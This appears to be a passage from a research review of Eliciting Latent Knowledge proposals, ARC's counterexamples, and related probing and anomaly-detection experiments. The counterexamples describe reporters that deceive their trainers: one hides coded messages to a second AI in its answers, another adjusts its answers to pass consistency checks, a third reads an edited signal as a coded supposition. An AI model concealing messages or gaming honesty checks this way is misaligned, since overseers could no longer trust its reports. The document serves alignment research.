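A sensitivity reward can use the same measure as the continuity penalty, the reporter's steepness, but with the opposite sign. The continuity penalty helps with worlds that are alike but look different to a viewer, such as the ninth and tenth robberies, while the sensitivity reward helps with worlds that look alike but differ. In the invented set of 1,000 pairs that illustrated the sentence-based predictor, the direct translator reversed its answer 100 times and the human simulator 5 times, so a sensitivity reward would favor the direct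 translator. Applying the reward and the penalty to the same pairs with equal weight would accomplish nothing, because they would cancel out.

A trainer could instead sort the pairs by their forecast videos, rewarding the reporter for changing its answer when the videos match and penalizing it for doing so when they differ slightly. The human simulator would score badly in both cases.

ARC's counterexample to the sensitivity reward is a reporter that works out which worlds a viewer would consider possible, then picks one using the latent state as a random seed. If a viewer would give a 50 percent chance that the diamond is a fake, this reporter says "fake" for about half of all latent states, whether or not the diamond is real. Its answers vary a lot, and it can still be simpler and faster than the direct translator.

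ARC does not discuss whether a continuity penalty would catch this reporter, but the answer seems to depend on how the reporter uses the seed. If it scrambles the latent state thoroughly, nearby states get unrelated answers, and its answers differ in about 500 of 1,000 pairs, compared with 100 for the direct translator. The penalty would then catch it even with a sentence-based predictor. But the reporter could instead use a single activation and answer "fake" whenever that activation is above the midpoint of its range. If the activation is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the states in each pair are at most 0.1 apart, at most about 10 pairs in 1,000 straddle the midpoint. The answers would still vary between distant states, including many with identical videos, so a combined scheme that rewarded variety among distant states would not catch this reporter.

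The largest group of prizewinners tried to exclude random answers by rewarding a reporter only if its answers help a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that hides a message to the second AI in its answers. It could encode the message in its choice of words or, if the trainer prevents that, in its answers about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

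### Asking a person to judge the pattern

Christiano and colleagues propose a penalty for inconsistency across inputs. Their algorithm picks a quantity, queries the reporter for its value in many situations and counts how often each answer occurs. A person then rates how implausible the resulting distribution is, and that rating becomes the penalty. Because the penalty does not use distances between latent states, a predictor whose latent states are sentences poses no special difficulty. However, the person has to be able to notice that the distribution is odd when a reporter describes only visible tampering.

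In an example from the 2021 report, the SmartVault normally has a 1 percent chance of stopping a robber and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems wrong. Some plans access one memory location repeatedly, which can corrupt the camera's software. The predictor models this effect and assigns such plans a 49 percent chance of tampering. People can see the memory accesses but do not understand them, so they still estimate the chance at 1 percent.

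With these plans, the diamond looks safe about half the time. Each time it does, the human simulator assigns equal probability to a successful defense and to tampering. Over all such plans, it therefore reports a safe diamond 25 percent of the time and tampering 25 percent of the time, but almost never both. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide about 6 percent of the time. Their correlation is roughly −0.3, even though tampering and the diamond's safety are unconnected in the world. The direct translator reports tampering 49 percent of the time, a safe diamond 1 percent and both about 0.5 percent, as expected if the two are independent. A person who noticed the human simulator's negative correlation could penalize it.

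A bad reporter could learn to pass this check by starting with the human simulator's answers, detecting correlations of this kind and adjusting the answers to cancel them. Choosing the right adjustments requires information about where human expectations are wrong, and getting it by running the predictor many times would take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model of intermediate size might be enough. If that model were twice the size of the human's Bayes net and the predictor were a trillion times the size of the net, the cheating would take almost no computation by comparison. They call their argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give the direct translator a large advantage in computation.

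### Changing the predictor in small steps

Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel won prizes for proposals to train a series of increasingly capable predictors, each with its own reporter. Each reporter is penalized according to how complex its difference from the previous one is. For a simple enough predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. After that, the hope is that updating an honest reporter will always be easier than replacing it with a human simulator.

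As a made-up example, suppose each update to the direct translator adds 5 units of complexity and switching to a human simulator adds 40. Over 100 predictors, the updates to the direct translator add 500 units, so a penalty on the final reporter's total complexity would favor the human simulator. If each training step penalizes only the complexity added in that step, the choice is between adding 5 units and adding 40, so the reporter remains a direct translator.

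ARC's objection is that a predictor may acquire a completely new way of modeling the world. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules, one predictor might track individual cells while another tracks gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid. A predictor could move gradually from the first method to the second by averaging their forecasts, giving the new method a weight of 1 percent at first. But the direct translator must include a complete translation of the new method as soon as it has any weight. If adding that translation has a difficulty of 60 and adding a human simulator for the new method has a difficulty of 40, the simulator is easier to add. The resulting reporter could be honest about whatever the predictor represents in the old way and dishonest about the rest.

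Here, as with the sentence-based predictor, a small change in one quantity requires a large change in the honest reporter. ARC considers whether the predictor might learn to translate between its two methods, which would help the reporter, but answers that the predictor might gain more by using the same resources to improve the new method.

### Changing the latent state on purpose

Abram Demski's prizewinning proposal uses the reporter to edit the predictor's latent state. The trainer picks a question and a different answer, such as "no" to whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and then follows these steps:

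1. Find the smallest change to the latent state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
2. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on what changed.
3. Ask the reporter other questions about the new state.
4. Have a person judge whether the answers make sense together.

If the reporter is a direct translator, the edit should remove the diamond from the predictor's model of the room, and the predictor's other predictions should change to match. For instance, it should now predict that a pressure sensor under the diamond reads zero.

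This works best if each answer depends on a fixed, small part of the latent state, which ARC does not think is possible in general. Otherwise a bad reporter can use some part of the predictor's computation as a signal. While the signal is normal, the reporter simulates a human answering questions. If the signal is altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a human answering questions on that supposition. Altering the signal can be a much smaller change than a realistic edit, so the search in step 1 will choose it. The answers will then be consistent with each other because the simulated human reasons sensibly about the supposition.

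The proposal therefore also relies on a measure of small change in the latent state. If the smallest edit that moves an answer from 0 to 1 has size d, the reporter's average steepness along that edit is 1/d, so searching for small edits means searching for directions in which the reporter is very steep. The result depends on how size is measured. ARC's example looks for the "sparsest" edit, the one that alters the fewest activations. Changing one activation by 10 is sparser than changing 100 activations by 0.1 each, but it is ten times as large in straight-line distance.

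A continuity penalty could catch the fake signal only if the trainer included edited latent states. A tiny change to the signal changes the reporter's answers abruptly, but pairs of states from ordinary runs of the predictor would not expose this, because the signal looks normal in all of them. The right answers for edited states may be unclear.

*MechELK*, a 2026 method for language models, also edits internal states, but to elicit an answer rather than to test a reporter. It adds a fixed direction to the activations, and researchers set the strength of the edit using questions where they know what the model knows. They can't calibrate it this way for thefts that nobody can label.

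### Penalties on other properties of the reporter

The remaining proposals measure properties of a reporter other than how its answers change between similar cases. Christiano and colleagues described several in 2021, and entrants proposed others.

| What the penalty measures | Why it might favor the direct translator | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large predictor may be more complex still |
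| Computation time | A human simulator must run human inference for each answer | If that inference is easy, looking things up in a huge predictor takes longer |
| Use of "downstream" variables, which the predictor computes late | A human simulator needs the finished video | A robber may disable the camera before deciding whether to steal, which settles what people will believe before what is true |
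| Number of activations used | The truth may depend on only a few | What people will believe may depend on fewer |
| Fit with many predictors | A human simulator works with any predictor that represents video in the same way | A reporter can recognize the expected predictor and talk nonsense with any other |
| Usefulness for predicting people | A human simulator contains a model of people | A reporter can contain that model in a scrambled form |
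| Information that survives compression of the latent state | A summary could answer questions without revealing the video | The compressor can simulate a human and store the conclusions |

Many of these counterexamples assume a predictor so large that translating from it is more complex or takes more computation than simulating a person. The objection to continuity requires only that the predictor be sentence-based, whatever its size. Combining continuity with a penalty on complexity or computation would still fail in ARC's game, because the breaker can assume a predictor that is both huge and sentence-based. The combination could be worthwhile for real networks, since it would fail only where the penalties together favored the human simulator.

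Christiano and colleagues were most hopeful about penalizing computation time, especially in combination with consistency checks. They thought it plausible, though less than 50 percent likely, that better versions of their penalties would force even a bad reporter to contain something like a direct translator, which developers might then extract.

### Picking a reporter after training

Readers discussing the contest results asked whether developers could train many reporters and identify the honest one afterward. One reply was that this is largely the same as using a regularizer, because any precise enough test for honesty could also serve as one. A reporter's steepness, for example, can be used to penalize reporters during training or to choose among them afterward. With a sentence-based predictor, it would favor the wrong reporter in both cases, for the same reason.

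Selection may still be less efficient than regularization. If training produced an honest reporter once in 1,000 runs, selection would take about 1,000 runs to find one, whereas a regularizer could make honest reporters more common. However, a commenter argued that selecting after training avoids rewarding a model for deception while it is still learning.

Another suggestion was to look for outliers, on the theory that human simulators would outnumber direct translators and mostly agree with one another. But there are exponentially many ways to modify a human simulator to behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, so an outlier is much more likely to be one of these modified simulators. ARC similarly argues that choosing reporters that agree with each other helps only if some of them are honest, and that most of the difficulty is in getting even one honest reporter into the group.

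### ARC's later direction

In November 2022, about ten months after the contest, Christiano described a different approach in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. It starts from ordinary cases in which the diamond stays put and the predictor forecasts a steady picture of it. Researchers would look for an explanation of that forecast in the predictor's weights, for instance that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. They would then check whether the same explanation applies to each new forecast.

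Christiano's example is close to the tenth robbery. A robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames, so the video does not change. The usual explanation for an unchanged video fails here because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. A test of this kind compares the reasons behind two forecasts, so it would not need similar latent states to describe similar worlds. But it needs a definition of "explanation", and ARC did not have an adequate one. At the time, about a third of ARC's research went into formalizing heuristic arguments, which estimate how a computation will behave without proving it, and another third into using such arguments to detect anomalies.

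*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) reports early experiments with many simpler detectors on language models trained to behave oddly in some situations. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

By November 2025, when the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* appeared, ARC had organized its work around its "matching sampling principle". This is the conjecture that, for any neural network architecture, some method of analyzing the weights can estimate the average behavior of typical networks at least as well as running them on random inputs. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, gives one reason a shift away from ELK might appeal. The visitor found ELK sensible as philosophy but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

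*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that presents one researcher's personal views, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". According to the overview, nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has made more concrete progress on estimation. For one basic type of network with random weights, it has a method that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does.

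Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the plan is to explain how a network produces its behavior in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and build a better loss function from those predictions. The aim is still to choose among models that perform equally well in training, but the choice now depends on an explanation of how the model works instead of simple measures such as steepness or size. Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but that the odds of finding them being tractable are less than even. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

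*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, part of a 2025 series of posts by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, includes an objection that recalls the difficulties with ELK. A search for explanations has limited capacity. It would have to use some of that capacity to explain a model's hidden scheming, which does not contribute to performance in training, without wasting the rest on other irrelevant details. A commenter who had since returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the group had much clearer answers than a year earlier.

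### Experiments with related penalties

No published experiment seems to test whether a continuity penalty favors an honest reporter over a human simulator. The closest work either trains probes, which are small models that read a network's activations much as a reporter would, or smooths the network itself.

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe with a consistency penalty and no labels. They paired each question with the answers "yes" and "no" and had the probe give a probability that each version was true, p⁺ and p⁻. The loss for each pair was

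(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. A continuity penalty would discourage a probe from reversing its answer after a small edit, but this loss requires the reversal. It therefore avoids the problem of the word "not", at least where researchers can write the negation themselves.

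However, it would not separate the two reporters. For a hidden theft, the direct translator might assign 0.02 to a statement and 0.98 to its negation, while the human simulator might assign 0.98 and 0.02. Both have a loss of 0.0004, because a deceived viewer's beliefs are as consistent under negation as the truth is.

Other work treats different wordings of an answer as neighbors. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) cites VINC-S, a 2024 method by Belrose and colleagues that builds invariance to paraphrase into a probe. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested paraphrases without adding such a penalty. The researchers took correct and incorrect answers to 817 questions, wrote each answer in five ways and measured the activations of the language model Qwen2-7B. In the part of the activations that best separated correct from incorrect answers, the variance between the two groups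 was about 17 times the variance among wordings of the same answer (4,223.64 against 242.80). A probe trained on the original wordings scored 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions, where chance is 0.5.

A probe can therefore be stable under rewording without a penalty for instability. But the rewordings mostly added stock openings such as "Simply put", and the truth never changed between them, so a human simulator would be just as stable.

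Ridge regression, a common way to fit linear probes, includes a continuity penalty. A linear probe multiplies the activations by a list of weights w and adds the results, so its greatest steepness is the length of w. Ridge regression penalizes the square of that length, which for a reporter this simple is also ARC's schematic penalty on complexity. *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (2026) used ridge regression to read physical quantities from the latent states of models that predict simulated environments. Without the penalty, some probes on a model whose latent states contain 768 numbers had strongly negative R² scores, which means they did worse than always guessing the average. Limiting steepness can thus make a probe more accurate on new data. However, the researchers knew the true quantities, so a dishonest probe had no gap between truth and human belief to exploit.

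*Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics* (2026) smooths the predictor rather than the reporter, as in the attempted repair of ARC's counterexample. The method penalizes DreamerV3, a system that learns by predicting its environment, when small changes in its inputs cause large changes in its latent state. The penalty made learning better and more consistent on simulated four-legged robots, which suggests that smoothing a predictor doesn't have to make it uncompetitive. The gains were weaker when the system worked from images, as the SmartVault does, and the researchers caution that the method may work less well in environments with abrupt changes.

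The penalty also works in the wrong direction for ELK, because it keeps latent states close together when the inputs are similar, even if the worlds are different and an honest reporter needs the states to be far apart. A predictor could satisfy the penalty by squeezing all its latent states into a smaller space, which would make the direct translator steeper.
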